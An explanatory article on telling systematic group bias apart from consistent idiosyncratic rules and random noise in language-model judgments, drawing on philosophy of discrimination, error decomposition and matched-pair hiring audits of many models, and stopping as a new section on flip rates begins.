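# Distinguishing systematic bias from principled idiosyncrasy in AI model judgments

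## Bias, principled idiosyncrasy and noise

Employers, hospitals and schools use AI models to help decide whom to interview, which patient to see first and what mark an essay earns. Most of these are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate text. Their judgments often differ from those of human experts, and they also differ from model to model. Some of these differences are bias against a social group, while others come from an unusual but consistent standard or from instability.

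Suppose a company uses a language model to screen applications for a warehouse manager's job. One applicant has nine years in the trade, good references and the right license, and most recruiters would offer her an interview. The model rejects her. Her name and a line about a community association suggest her ethnicity, and her work history has a one-year gap.

At least three explanations fit. The model may have marked her down for her ethnicity. That would be group-directed bias, a systematic shift in a model's judgments caused by a person's actual or signaled membership of a social group. Her name and the line about the association are the group signal, the part of the input that indicates which group she belongs to. Or the model may reject everyone with a year out of work. If that rule is relevant to the job, the rejection is a principled idiosyncrasy, an unusual judgment based on a stable,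 relevant rule that mentions no group and applies to everyone alike. Or the model might have passed the same application a minute later. That would be noise, variation in judgments of the same case that follows no stable rule.

The rejection alone cannot separate these explanations. They do make different predictions about what happens when someone alters the application and submits it again.

| Change to the application | Group-directed bias | Principled idiosyncrasy | Noise |
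|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a re-run | Usually a rejection again | A rejection again | Sometimes a rejection, sometimes an interview |
| Harmless rewording | Usually a rejection again | A rejection again | Flips with no pattern |
| Another group signal | Better odds of an interview, and the same shift for similar applicants | No change | Flips no more often than on a re-run, in no steady direction |
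| No employment gap | Still worse odds than an identical applicant from another group | An interview | No dependable change |

These are predictions about rates, and real models mix the three. Suppose the model passes this application on 30% of runs under the original name and on 50% under a name from another group. Someone who ran each version once would see the same verdict for both half of the time and the reverse of the true effect 15% of the time. In Nesterak's interview, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman held that people can recognize bias in a single decision, as when an employer turns a woman down because she is a woman, while noise exists only in the statistics of many judgments. Nobody directly observes a model's reason for a verdict, so evidence of bias, like evidence of noise, has to come from counts over many runs.

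### What makes a judgment discriminatory

Much of the philosophy of discrimination is about that "because". Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen gave an influential account in 2013, which Holroyd (2017), in *The social psychology of discrimination*, sets out condition by condition. An agent discriminates against one person in relation to another, by some act, if and only if:

1. the first person has a property that the second lacks, or the agent believes so;
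2. the agent treats the first person worse than it treats, or would treat, the second;
3. it does so because of that property, or because of its belief about the property;
4. the property is membership of a socially salient group to which the second person does not belong;
5. acts of this type are common and leave people with the property worse off, or would do so if they were common, or the agent acts out of dislike for these people or a belief that they are inferior or should keep apart.

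A group is socially salient if perceived membership of it shapes how people interact across a wide range of settings. Groups defined by race, gender or age are examples.

The third condition is hard to apply to a language model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* distinguishes two readings of it. On the motivational reading, the agent must count the property among its reasons for the worse treatment, and it is unclear what would establish that for a model. On the explanatory reading, the property only has to cause the treatment. The standard check is a "but for" test of whether the worse treatment would disappear if the property were removed and everything else stayed the same. Auditors can closely approximate this test with a matched pair, two inputs meant to be identical except for the group signal.

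The "but for" test is known to fail when two causes are each sufficient, because removing one does not change the outcome. Suppose a model rejects everyone with an employment gap and also rejects most members of one ethnic group. It would reject the warehouse applicant under any name because of her employment gap, so her matched pair would show no bias. Auditors therefore also need pairs without the gap, or without any other feature that is sufficient for rejection.

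The fourth condition excludes mere quirks, and philosophers dispute whether it should. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Private Discrimination*, a paper of 2006, imagines an employer who prefers applicants with green eyes. He calls this an "idiosyncrasy" and doubts that it amounts to discrimination in the relevant sense, because eye color matters almost nowhere else in social life. The applicants who lose out can find employers who are indifferent to eye color, and will conclude that this one was an oddball. (That consolation is thinner if many employers use the same model, since the applicant then meets the same quirk everywhere.)

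Lippert-Rasmussen concedes that such dislikes can be as bad as genuine discrimination. He finds it very hard to see why social salience should matter morally when he compares racial discrimination with an otherwise similar hostility to anyone with an ancestor from Inverness. Thomsen argues in *But Some Groups Are More Equal Than Others* (2013) that limiting discrimination to a definable set of groups is morally arbitrary and untenable. But dropping the limit also creates problems. An employer who hires only relatives, or who picks by tossing a coin, holds an irrelevant trait against the rejected applicants, yet "discrimination" seems the wrong word for either practice. As a possible middle course, Holroyd suggests indexing salience to a context. Psychologists have induced people to favor their own group after sorting them by whether they overestimated or underestimated the number of dots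 on a page. Those groups were salient inside the laboratory, so on this view the favoritism counts as discrimination.

The dispute reveals a fourth possibility for anyone auditing a model, which is a rule that is consistent but indefensible. For example, a model might mark down every applicant whose surname begins with K. This rule doesn't target a social group, but the letter has nothing to do with running a warehouse. An audit that looked only for effects of race and sex would miss it.

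The discussion so far concerns direct discrimination, where the agent represents the person as a member of the group and this explains the treatment. Indirect discrimination works through a rule that names no group but falls harder on one. The Stanford entry's example is an employer who fires everybody under five feet ten, and so fires more women than men. Height here is a proxy, a feature correlated with membership of a group. For Lippert-Rasmussen, the history of a rule can also matter. An employer who hires for physical strength because the machines require it does not discriminate directly against women. He may still do so indirectly, and perhaps blamelessly, if male dominance explains why nobody designed machines that women could operate equally well. Direct and indirect discrimination are harder to distinguish when the proxy is perfect. If every woman were under five feet ten and every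 man over it, the height rule would sort people exactly as an explicit bar on women does.

"Bias", like "discrimination", can be a description or an accusation. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that in one sense, to discriminate is only to treat people differently to somebody's disadvantage, which nobody can avoid. In another sense, it is to act wrongly, so it is pointless to ask whether discrimination is ever justified. His own definition falls between the two, and he calls meeting it "a good, but fallible, indicator of moral wrongness". "Group-directed bias" is a descriptive term. A medical model that correctly puts women at higher risk of breast cancer because they are women still shows a group-directed shift. Measurement can establish that a shift exists and how large it is, but showing that it wrongs anyone takes a further argument.

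### Bias and noise as parts of error

Statisticians use "bias" in another sense, to mean average error. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference between bias and noise with targets at a shooting range. A biased team's shots cluster away from the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's shots scatter. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye is invisible, a viewer can still see the scatter but not the bias. One can therefore measure noise without knowing the right answer.

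The book divides error into four parts:

squared error = bias² + level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The left side is an average over many judgments. The formula combines three smaller ones. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) gives the first two, that mean squared error is bias² plus noise², and that noise² is level noise² plus pattern noise². *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) gives the third, which splits pattern noise² into a stable part and an occasion part. Level noise is the difference in average severity between judges. Pattern noise occurs when a judge is harsher or milder on a particular case than the judge's average severity would suggest. It is stable if the same departure recurs each time, and occasion noise if it comes from something temporary, such as a doctor's fatigue or the randomness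 in how a language model picks its words.

In an invented example, two models mark two essays that both deserve 70. Averaged over many runs, model A gives them 72 and 64, and model B gives them 58 and 66. The overall average is 65, so the bias is −5 and its square is 25. A averages 68 and B averages 62, each 3 away from 65, so level noise is 9. Each of the four marks is 4 away from its model's average, so stable pattern noise is 16. If single runs scatter around these marks with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2, occasion noise adds 4. The total is 54, which equals the mean squared error of the individual marks.

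"Bias" here means only that the two models together mark too low, and nothing in the 25 concerns a social group. A review of the book on Econlib gives the example of a lender that turns down more applicants than it should, which is biased in the same sense. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 99.5% of one automated judge's errors on a set of essays were marks below those given by trained human raters. That is a large average error, but it doesn't show whether the judge treats one group of writers worse than another. Conversely, a model that gives group X five marks too few and an equally large group Y five marks too many has a bias of zero in the book's sense, but a group-directed bias of ten marks.

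Idiosyncrasy belongs mostly in the 16. Model A may give more weight to argument and model B to grammar, and each will then depart from its average on the same essays every time. Doherty and colleagues object to calling this noise. Their research tradition calls the consistent part of a person's judgments judgment policy, which reflects goals, values, training and experience, and they think differences in policy often express honest differences of opinion. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* repeats a related point from earlier work, that two judges who follow different fixed rules will produce noise, in the book's sense, without any randomness. When auditing a model, it is more useful to reserve "noise" for variation that follows no stable rule, which is roughly the book's occasion noise.

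AI judges seem to differ from one another considerably in this stable way. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models score the same outputs. The standard deviation between models ranged from 0.100 to 0.221 depending on the measure, compared with 0.043 to 0.054 when one model scored the same output ten times. Part of the gap was level noise, since one model averaged 0.898 on faithfulness and another 0.823. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models on moral dilemmas. One model gave identical verdicts on repetition in 96.1% of scenarios, and another, DeepSeek, did so in 86.6%. Any two of the four agreed only 63.4% to 77.3% of the time, so randomness between runs accounts for little of their disagreement.

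Stable disagreement is not necessarily principled, however. Suppose model B gave the first essay 58 because its writer used a dialect that B marks down. That would be group-directed bias, but it would be counted in the same 16. Wahid and colleagues note that a psychological bias adds to the bias term if the judges share it, and to noise if it differs from judge to judge. Likewise, a prejudice that every model shares adds to the average error, while one peculiar to a single model adds mostly to stable pattern noise, along with that model's standards for grammar. The decomposition measures the size of the stable part but does not identify what the pattern depends on.

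The error equation also needs a true value. *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023) cites the book's own warning that the equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, because error depends on there being a right answer. Moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, and for many essays the closest substitute is another rater's opinion. In these cases, an auditor can still measure how much verdicts vary and whether they shift with the group signal, but cannot compute an average error.

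### When an idiosyncrasy is principled

Five conditions together justify calling an unusual judgment principled:

1. It is stable on repetition, including after harmless rewording.
2. The group signal does not move it.
3. A rule that names no group predicts it.
4. The rule applies alike to new cases and to mirrored ones, in which the deciding fact belongs to a member of the other group.
5. The rule is relevant to the task.

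The first condition rules out only noise, since a prejudiced model can be perfectly consistent. Fixing a model's settings does not guarantee consistency. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one model acting as a judge reversed 4.94% of its verdicts on identical re-runs of one test set, and another reversed 0.13%. The second condition rules out a direct response to the signal, but not a rule that works through a proxy.

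The third condition can easily seem to be met when it isn't, because anyone who looks at enough features of enough applications can find a rule that fits the verdicts already given. Fixing the rule first and then testing it on new cases guards against this. Doherty and colleagues describe such a study of people, in which 16 managers of insurance agencies judged 200 profiles from a company's files, each with 66 pieces of information. The researchers fitted an equation to each manager's judgments and checked it on 160 further cases. The correlations, after correction for overfitting, ran from 0.45 to 0.70 (1 would be a perfect match), so the managers had policies and followed them with low to moderate consistency. A model's judgments should not be expected to fit a rule perfectly either.

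The fourth condition detects rules that a model enforces selectively, for instance by rejecting one group's applicants for a gap and excusing the same gap in another's. A thought experiment in *Private Discrimination* illustrates even-handed application. In it, men never live past seventy and women always reach a thousand. Doctors who cannot save everyone choose men over women, on the ground that any woman gets at least 930 more years than any man. Between two men, or two women, they save the younger. The policy disadvantages every woman who competes with a man for treatment, yet Lippert-Rasmussen denies that it is sex discrimination, because the doctors attach no intrinsic significance to sex. This is believable because the doctors apply the same rule about years of life when both patients are the same sex and sex cannot affect the choice.

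The fifth condition is a value judgment. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and now sends every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. The rule is stable and predictable, but whether a patient's occupation is a fair ground for an invasive test depends partly on evidence about farmers' hearts and partly on how one weighs a missed diagnosis against a needless procedure. A factor can also be useful to the decision-maker without being relevant. A restaurant owner with racist customers might lose money by hiring staff of a certain race, but refusing to hire them would still be discrimination.

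### A worked example

For the warehouse job, the model might reject everyone with a one-year employment gap and pass everyone else. If 40% of applicants in group X and 15% in group Y have such a gap, then 60% of X and 85% of Y pass. The ratio of these pass rates is 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71, which is below the four-fifths threshold that US guidance uses for adverse impact. Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whatever the cause.

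If the group signal is swapped on every application and the work history stays the same, no verdict changes. But the model rejects a Y applicant who had passed if a gap is added to their work history, and passes a rejected X applicant if their gap is removed. Among applicants without a gap, both groups pass at 100%. The gap is a confounder, a factor linked to both the group and the judgment, and it makes the model appear to respond to the group in the raw pass rates.

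The model meets the first four conditions, provided re-runs and rewording don't change its verdicts. Whether it meets the fifth is debatable. An employer might say that a year away weakens skills the job needs. A critic might answer that a person doesn't lose nine years' experience in one year, or that people in group X take time out mostly to look after relatives. Neither disputes that the model ignores group membership, but its verdicts still disadvantage group X.

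### Reading the numbers

The reliability of a comparison such as 60% against 85% depends on the number of applications. With 200 applicants in each group, the difference of 25 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 33 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in about 95% of repeated samples. With only 20 applicants in each group, the interval is about −2 to 52 points, which includes zero.

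A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By the usual approximation, the p-value is about 0.08 for the small sample and below one in a million for the large one. A significant difference in pass rates can still come entirely from the employment gap, and an insignificant result may only mean that the sample was too small.

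Audits often test many groups, jobs and models at once, which makes false alarms more likely. With twenty independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance that at least one is significant at the 0.05 level is 64%. Researchers therefore correct for multiple comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.0025. It is strict and will miss some real effects. Other methods limit the expected share of false alarms among significant findings.

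Many studies report effects in log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen: 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5 for group X and 0.85 / 0.15 = 5.67 for group Y. Log-odds are the natural logarithms of these, 0.41 and 1.73, and the difference between the groups is 1.33. The scale is convenient because it has no floor or ceiling and effects on it can be added. An increase of 0.41 in log-odds raises a model's chance of passing someone from 50% to 60%, but from 95% only to about 96.6%. The same bias can therefore look large in borderline cases and almost disappear in easy ones. An odds ratio can also sound far more drastic than a ratio of rates for the same decisions. Here the odds ratio is 1.5 / 5.67 = 0.26, while the ratio of rates is 0.60 / 0.85 = 0.71.

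*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses this scale to break down the verdicts of model judges that choose between two answers. It treats the log-odds of a verdict as the sum of five terms: the merit of the case, weighted by how strongly the judge responds to merit; the judge's general leaning; the effect of a condition, such as the order of the answers; the judge's own reaction to that condition; and a remainder for variation the other terms don't explain. If the condition is a changed name, the two condition terms together measure how far the group signalled by the name moves that judge's verdict.

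## Changing only the group signal

Social scientists tested employers by changing the group signal long before anyone tested language models this way. In a correspondence audit, researchers send out applications from fictitious people, vary what each one reveals about the applicant's group, and count the callbacks (invitations to the next stage).

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known example in 2004. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, some under names common among Black Americans and others under names common among white Americans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives a callback rate of about 6.5% for Black-sounding names and a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, so white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported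 a much larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms. Their headline figure was a gap of 2.1 points, while Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points, adjusted for employer and occupation.

An employer who receives the same résumé under two names will notice, so researchers auditing employers have to vary the résumés, assign the names at random and use large samples to even out the differences. They also cannot ask an employer to decide the same case again from scratch. If a language model keeps no record of earlier requests, an auditor can show it both members of an exact matched pair and repeat the question as often as the budget allows. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had every model judge each of 216 founder profiles 25 times. Facchini credits Gaebler and colleagues (2024) with proposing correspondence experiments as an audit for language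 models.

Testing a model is more convenient than sending applications to employers, but it doesn't measure real decisions as callbacks do. The model's "yes" is a response to a prompt that the auditor wrote, and a company may use a different prompt or give the model more information about the applicant.

The audit by Gao and colleagues shows the procedure at scale:

1. They drew 6,007 entry-level US job postings, matched to the kinds of firms in the 2022 field experiment.
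2. For each posting they built four pairs of candidate profiles. The members of a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.
3. They sent each profile to the model separately, along with the firm, job title, location and date of the posting. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
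4. They compared the two answers within each pair.

After the removal of incomplete records, this gave 24,024 pairs for each model.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

The callback gap is the callback rate for white names minus the rate for Black names. Pairs in which both candidates pass, or both fail, add the same amount to each rate and cancel out. Only the discordant pairs remain. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate passes, *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate passes, and *n* the number of all pairs, then:

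gap = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *n*

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that Gao and colleagues date to May 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443. The gap is 100 × (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favor of white names.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could produce such a lopsided split. If the model favors neither group, each discordant pair is equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. With 1,396 tosses one would expect 698 on each side, with a standard deviation of about 19. The observed 953 is almost 14 standard deviations away. The test expresses this as:

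χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

The 1 in the formula is a small correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level, so a value of 186 practically rules out chance.

The bias may still be small, because with 24,024 pairs McNemar's test can detect effects too small for most employers to notice in their own records. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same answer to both candidates in 94% of pairs. It passed about 91% of all candidates, which implies pass rates of roughly 92.1% for white names and 89.9% for Black names. The ratio of those rates is 0.98, well above the four-fifths threshold below which a ratio indicates adverse impact.

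GPT-oss-120b, a later OpenAI model, had 2,803 discordant pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5-turbo, but they split 1,382 to 1,421 and the gap was only −0.16 points. Changing the name often changed this model's answer, but with almost no overall direction. That could be noise, a reaction to particular names, or opposite effects in different jobs. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero and treated the decisions as deterministic, but a model with fixed settings can still change its decision on a re-run.

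McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. But four pairs share each posting, and a posting that makes one candidate borderline may do the same to the others. Gao and colleagues therefore used a cluster bootstrap, in which they drew 6,006 postings at random from their 6,006, allowing repeats, kept all four pairs from each posting drawn, and recalculated the gap. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. The usual formula for independent pairs gives the same interval to two decimal places, so clustering by posting made little difference for this model.

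Names form clusters as well. Each name on the auditors' lists appears in many pairs, and one name that a model treats unusually badly can move the whole average. Facchini treats the name as the unit of inference for this reason, while Gao and colleagues resampled only postings. Their intervals show how precisely they measured the gap for their own lists of names. An interval meant to cover other names would probably be wider. (What a name conveys besides race or gender is a separate problem.)

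### Fourteen models under one prompt

Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models from eight developers on race, and thirteen of them on gender. The gender test used 48,048 pairs per model. In the table, a positive gap means the model favored white or male candidates, and a negative gap means it favored Black or female candidates. An asterisk marks a gap whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

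| Model | Release date given | Callback rate, race test | Race gap (points) | Discordant pairs, white to Black | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12* | 953 to 443 | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | 1,099 to 1,183 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | 381 to 527 | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | 1,460 to 2,183 | −0.84* |
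| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | 46% | −0.70* | 404 to 571 | −0.41* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | 428 to 467 | −0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37* | 926 to 1,016 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 to 1,421 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | 985 to 1,234 | −2.12* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40* | 786 to 881 | not reported |
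| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | 543 to 792 | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 871 to 904 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67* | 193 to 354 | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | 511 to 895 | −0.67* |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model to favor white names, and the only one to favor men significantly. Nine of the thirteen later models favored Black names, and seven of those results survive a Bonferroni correction for fourteen tests. Ten of the twelve later models in the gender test favored women. Claude 3 Haiku's gender gap was the only gap in the study large enough to put the ratio of callback rates below the four-fifths threshold. At an overall callback rate of 25%, its 5.80-point gap means about 22.1% of men and 27.9% of women passed, a ratio of 0.79.

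GPT-oss-120b passed 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, even though both tests used the same prompt and postings. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which makes the model's results hard to trust.

### Has the bias reversed?

Gao and colleagues describe their main finding as a reversal across model generations. They suggest that early models reproduced the pro-white patterns in their training text, that later rounds of post-training (when developers shape how a model behaves) pushed models toward favoring minority candidates, and that better techniques then brought them closer to neutral.

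The evidence that these later models rarely favor white names is good, at least for this task. Thirteen models from eight developers took the same test, and none showed a significant pro-white gap. The claim about generations is much weaker, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 and differs from the others in more than age. It passed 91% of candidates in the race test, while the others passed between 13% and 78%, and a gap in percentage points depends partly on the pass rate. Llama-3.1-8B has a larger gap than GPT-3.5-turbo in percentage points, in the opposite direction, but a smaller one in log-odds (about 0.12 compared with 0.26).

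In 2023, Veldanda and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a few models and detected no bias by race or gender. Gao and colleagues object that the résumés in that study also differed in education and experience, which makes the effect of race hard to isolate. That is a fair reason to prefer matched pairs, but it isn't evidence that a second 2023 model favored white candidates.

The later drift toward neutrality comes mainly from OpenAI's models, whose race gap went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14. The newest model in the panel, GLM-5.1, has the second-largest pro-Black gap, while Llama-3.3-70B was already close to zero in November 2024. The later models as a whole show no obvious trend.

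Gao and colleagues also report that the race and gender gaps are positively correlated across models, which they take as a sign of a common cause in alignment training. The correlation calculated from their tables is about 0.31 for the thirteen models with both results, but −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. A better test of this explanation would compare the same model before and after post-training on the same pairs.

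The paper concludes that the direction of bias depends partly on how people prompt a model, but its design holds the prompt constant and so cannot show this. Facchini cites Salinas and colleagues (2024), who found that gaps between names depend on the information in the prompt, and Tanlamai and colleagues (2026), who found that an instruction to ignore discrimination-related content can widen a racial gap. The models in the main audit saw little about each job beyond its title, employer and location, and had to answer in one word. For GPT-5.4-mini, the researchers also switched off the model's reasoning. Its null result therefore applies to one-word answers given without reasoning, and an employer who leaves reasoning on would need a separate test.

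### A headline from embedding models

A widely reported 2024 result seems to contradict these findings. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington found a significant preference for white-associated names in 85.1% of their tests and for Black-associated names in 8.6%. The university's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) described the systems they tested as three state-of-the-art large language models.

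Rozado (2026) notes in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* that these models were embedding models. Developers build embedding models from language models, but an embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning instead of writing an answer. The researchers had each model convert the job description and the résumés into numbers, then ranked the résumés by how close they were to the job description. They did not ask the models to judge whether a candidate was qualified. A name slightly changes a résumé's numbers, which is enough to alter the order of otherwise identical résumés. The finding matters for software that searches résumés by text similarity, but it is little evidence of what a chat model will decide when asked to screen a candidate.

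The headline figure is the share of statistical tests that found a significant preference, so it doesn't measure how large the preference was. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include both Wilson and Caliskan, made this criticism in a reanalysis. The original data covered 80 names, nine occupations and 39,814 combinations of a job description with a set of equally qualified candidates. For GritLM, one of the three models, the reanalysis compared white men with Black men among the top 50 candidates and divided the lower selection rate by the higher.

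The average ratio was 0.763, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.759 to 0.768. Individual rankings ranged from 0.042, an almost complete exclusion of one group, to an equal 1.0. Under the four-fifths threshold, 55% of the rankings were discriminatory. Under a lower threshold of 0.666, which Wilson and colleagues derived from a test of statistical significance, only 21% were. The choice of threshold affects this share far more than sampling error, which was about one percentage point either way.

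The study's measure also always divides the lower rate by the higher, so it cannot exceed 1 and does not record which group did worse. Chance alone will therefore pull the average below 1. If someone shuffles 50 white and 50 Black candidates at random and takes the first 50, the ratio will fall below 0.8 about 32% of the time and below 0.666 about 3% of the time. If the study's pools were similar, its 55% and 21% still point to a real effect of names, but a good part of the 55% would have occurred without one.

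Wilson and colleagues also reviewed earlier work on fairness in hiring tools. Of 28 sets of results, 21 included no estimate of variability, so readers cannot tell whether those results are precise or due to chance.

### When opposite gaps cancel

An average gap of zero can mean that a model ignores the group signal, or that it favors one group in some jobs and the other group elsewhere. Suppose an auditor submits 500 matched pairs for welding jobs and 500 for nursing jobs. In the 50 discordant welding pairs, the model favors the man 40 times and the woman 10 times. For nursing, the numbers are reversed. The pooled gap is zero, but each occupation alone has a gap of 6 percentage points and a McNemar statistic of 29² / 50 = 16.8, which is highly significant.

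*Automating Inequality?*, a Bocconi University study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, found this kind of pattern. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random, and then had models assess applications. The average gender gap in screening scores across all occupations was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones.

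In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, an AI professor at Toulouse Business School who was not an author of the study, described how large the differences were. In the most segregated occupations, men's and women's scores differed by about 2.7%. Where fewer than 10% of workers were women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. Recommended salaries differed by 1.6% on average, or about $79 a month on $5,000. Carrasco Farré argues that auditors should examine each occupation separately, because a system that is unfair in every occupation could still appear fair on average.

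A model that marks down whichever sex is rarer in an occupation is biased by group, even though the direction of the bias depends on the job. In *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) generated more than 14,000 synthetic Mexican CVs and found similar asymmetries between occupations when they swapped the name and stated gender. Because two studies found similar patterns in different labor markets, the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of one set of prompts.

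The Bocconi project first reached a simpler conclusion than the one it published. Elass (2024) registered the plan in May 2024 as *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Models would write and screen résumés after being told that the applicant was a woman, that the applicant was a man, or nothing about gender. That December, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported in a seminar abstract that the models discriminated against women, most strongly in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. The published study still found a disadvantage in male-dominated occupations, but also found that advantages elsewhere offset it.

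Testing for gaps occupation by occupation is likely to produce false positives. With 98 occupations and six models, about 29 of the 588 comparisons would be significant by chance alone. It is safer to predict one pattern in advance, for example that the gap will grow as the share of women in an occupation falls, and test only that.

The study also shows a limit of the usual name swap. A model had written different résumés for men and women, and even after the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could identify the assigned gender 81% of the time. Swapping names on a fixed résumé misses the effect of these differences, although a real applicant who used a model to write a résumé would be exposed to it. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already tested scoring and writing separately in an audit of GPT-3.5, which scored résumés under 32 names in one experiment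 and wrote résumés in another.

Bot Mutiny reports that stating an applicant's gender did not always produce the same pattern as implying it with a name, so finding no effect with one does not rule out an effect with the other. Instructions gave little control over the bias. According to Carrasco Farré, asking a model to be neutral left most of the bias in place, while asking it to favor women raised their scores by more than 20%, several times the gap it was supposed to correct.

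### How long a result remains valid

An audit describes the model that answered on the day of the test. Companies usually access a model through a provider's service, using an identifier such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", and the provider controls what that identifier returns. Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result can become outdated. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, such as by adding safety filters or changing default settings. In product drift, the provider retires or replaces the model.

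Facchini ran the same audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all. The models played a venture capital investor and decided whether to fund a startup and how much to give it. The business pitch stayed fixed while the founder's name and university changed. Each name signaled a gender and one of six origins, such as French, Kurdish or Roma. The universities were either elite, such as Harvard and Oxford, or less prestigious ones in the same countries.

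Facchini tested four models in the first round. By the second, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used to access it. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated identifier and received exactly the same prompts, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly. The extra money it gave to founders from elite universities had fallen to about four-fifths of the original amount.

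The preference for elite universities, however, persisted in all 16 combinations of model and date. When Facchini tested six models on six different pitches, it appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from one model. Successor models also had the preference, but to different degrees, and one showed it in whether it invested rather than how much. An old audit may therefore still be a reasonable guide to the direction of a widely shared preference, but its figures no longer apply to the model in use.

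A preference for elite universities is not bias against a social group, and Facchini does not claim that it is unfair, which limits this evidence. Facchini chose the preference because it is large and common to many models, so a small race or gender gap may be less durable. Facchini also developed the theory after seeing the results of the first two rounds, and did not record in 2025 which model the provider's system reported using. Version drift is therefore a plausible interpretation of the change in GPT-4.1, not an observed cause. Of the earlier studies Facchini cites, one found large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023, and another found GPT-3.5 largely consistent between an early and a late version on 18 biases in managerial decisions.

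The problem also affects the supposed reversal in hiring bias. Gao and colleagues give a name and a release month for GPT-3.5-turbo, but no dated version. A provider can change the model behind a name, so a result under that name may not describe the model as it was in May 2023. Reporting the dated version and the date of each request would make the comparison between generations easier to check.

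New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. The providers in Facchini's review promised between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, and gave less notice than promised in both cases that could be checked. Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes instead of on a fixed schedule, and labeling every response with the version that produced it. An employer who runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers can prevent such changes by keeping the same files and settings.

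## How often the answer changes when nothing relevant does

In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, changing the name altered GPT-oss-120b's answer in about 12% of matched pairs, with almost no overall direction. This share is called the flip rate. Some of those answers might have changed anyway, on a re-run or after a harmless rewording. The rate at which that happens is the model's noise floor, and the flip rate means little until an auditor compares it with that floor.

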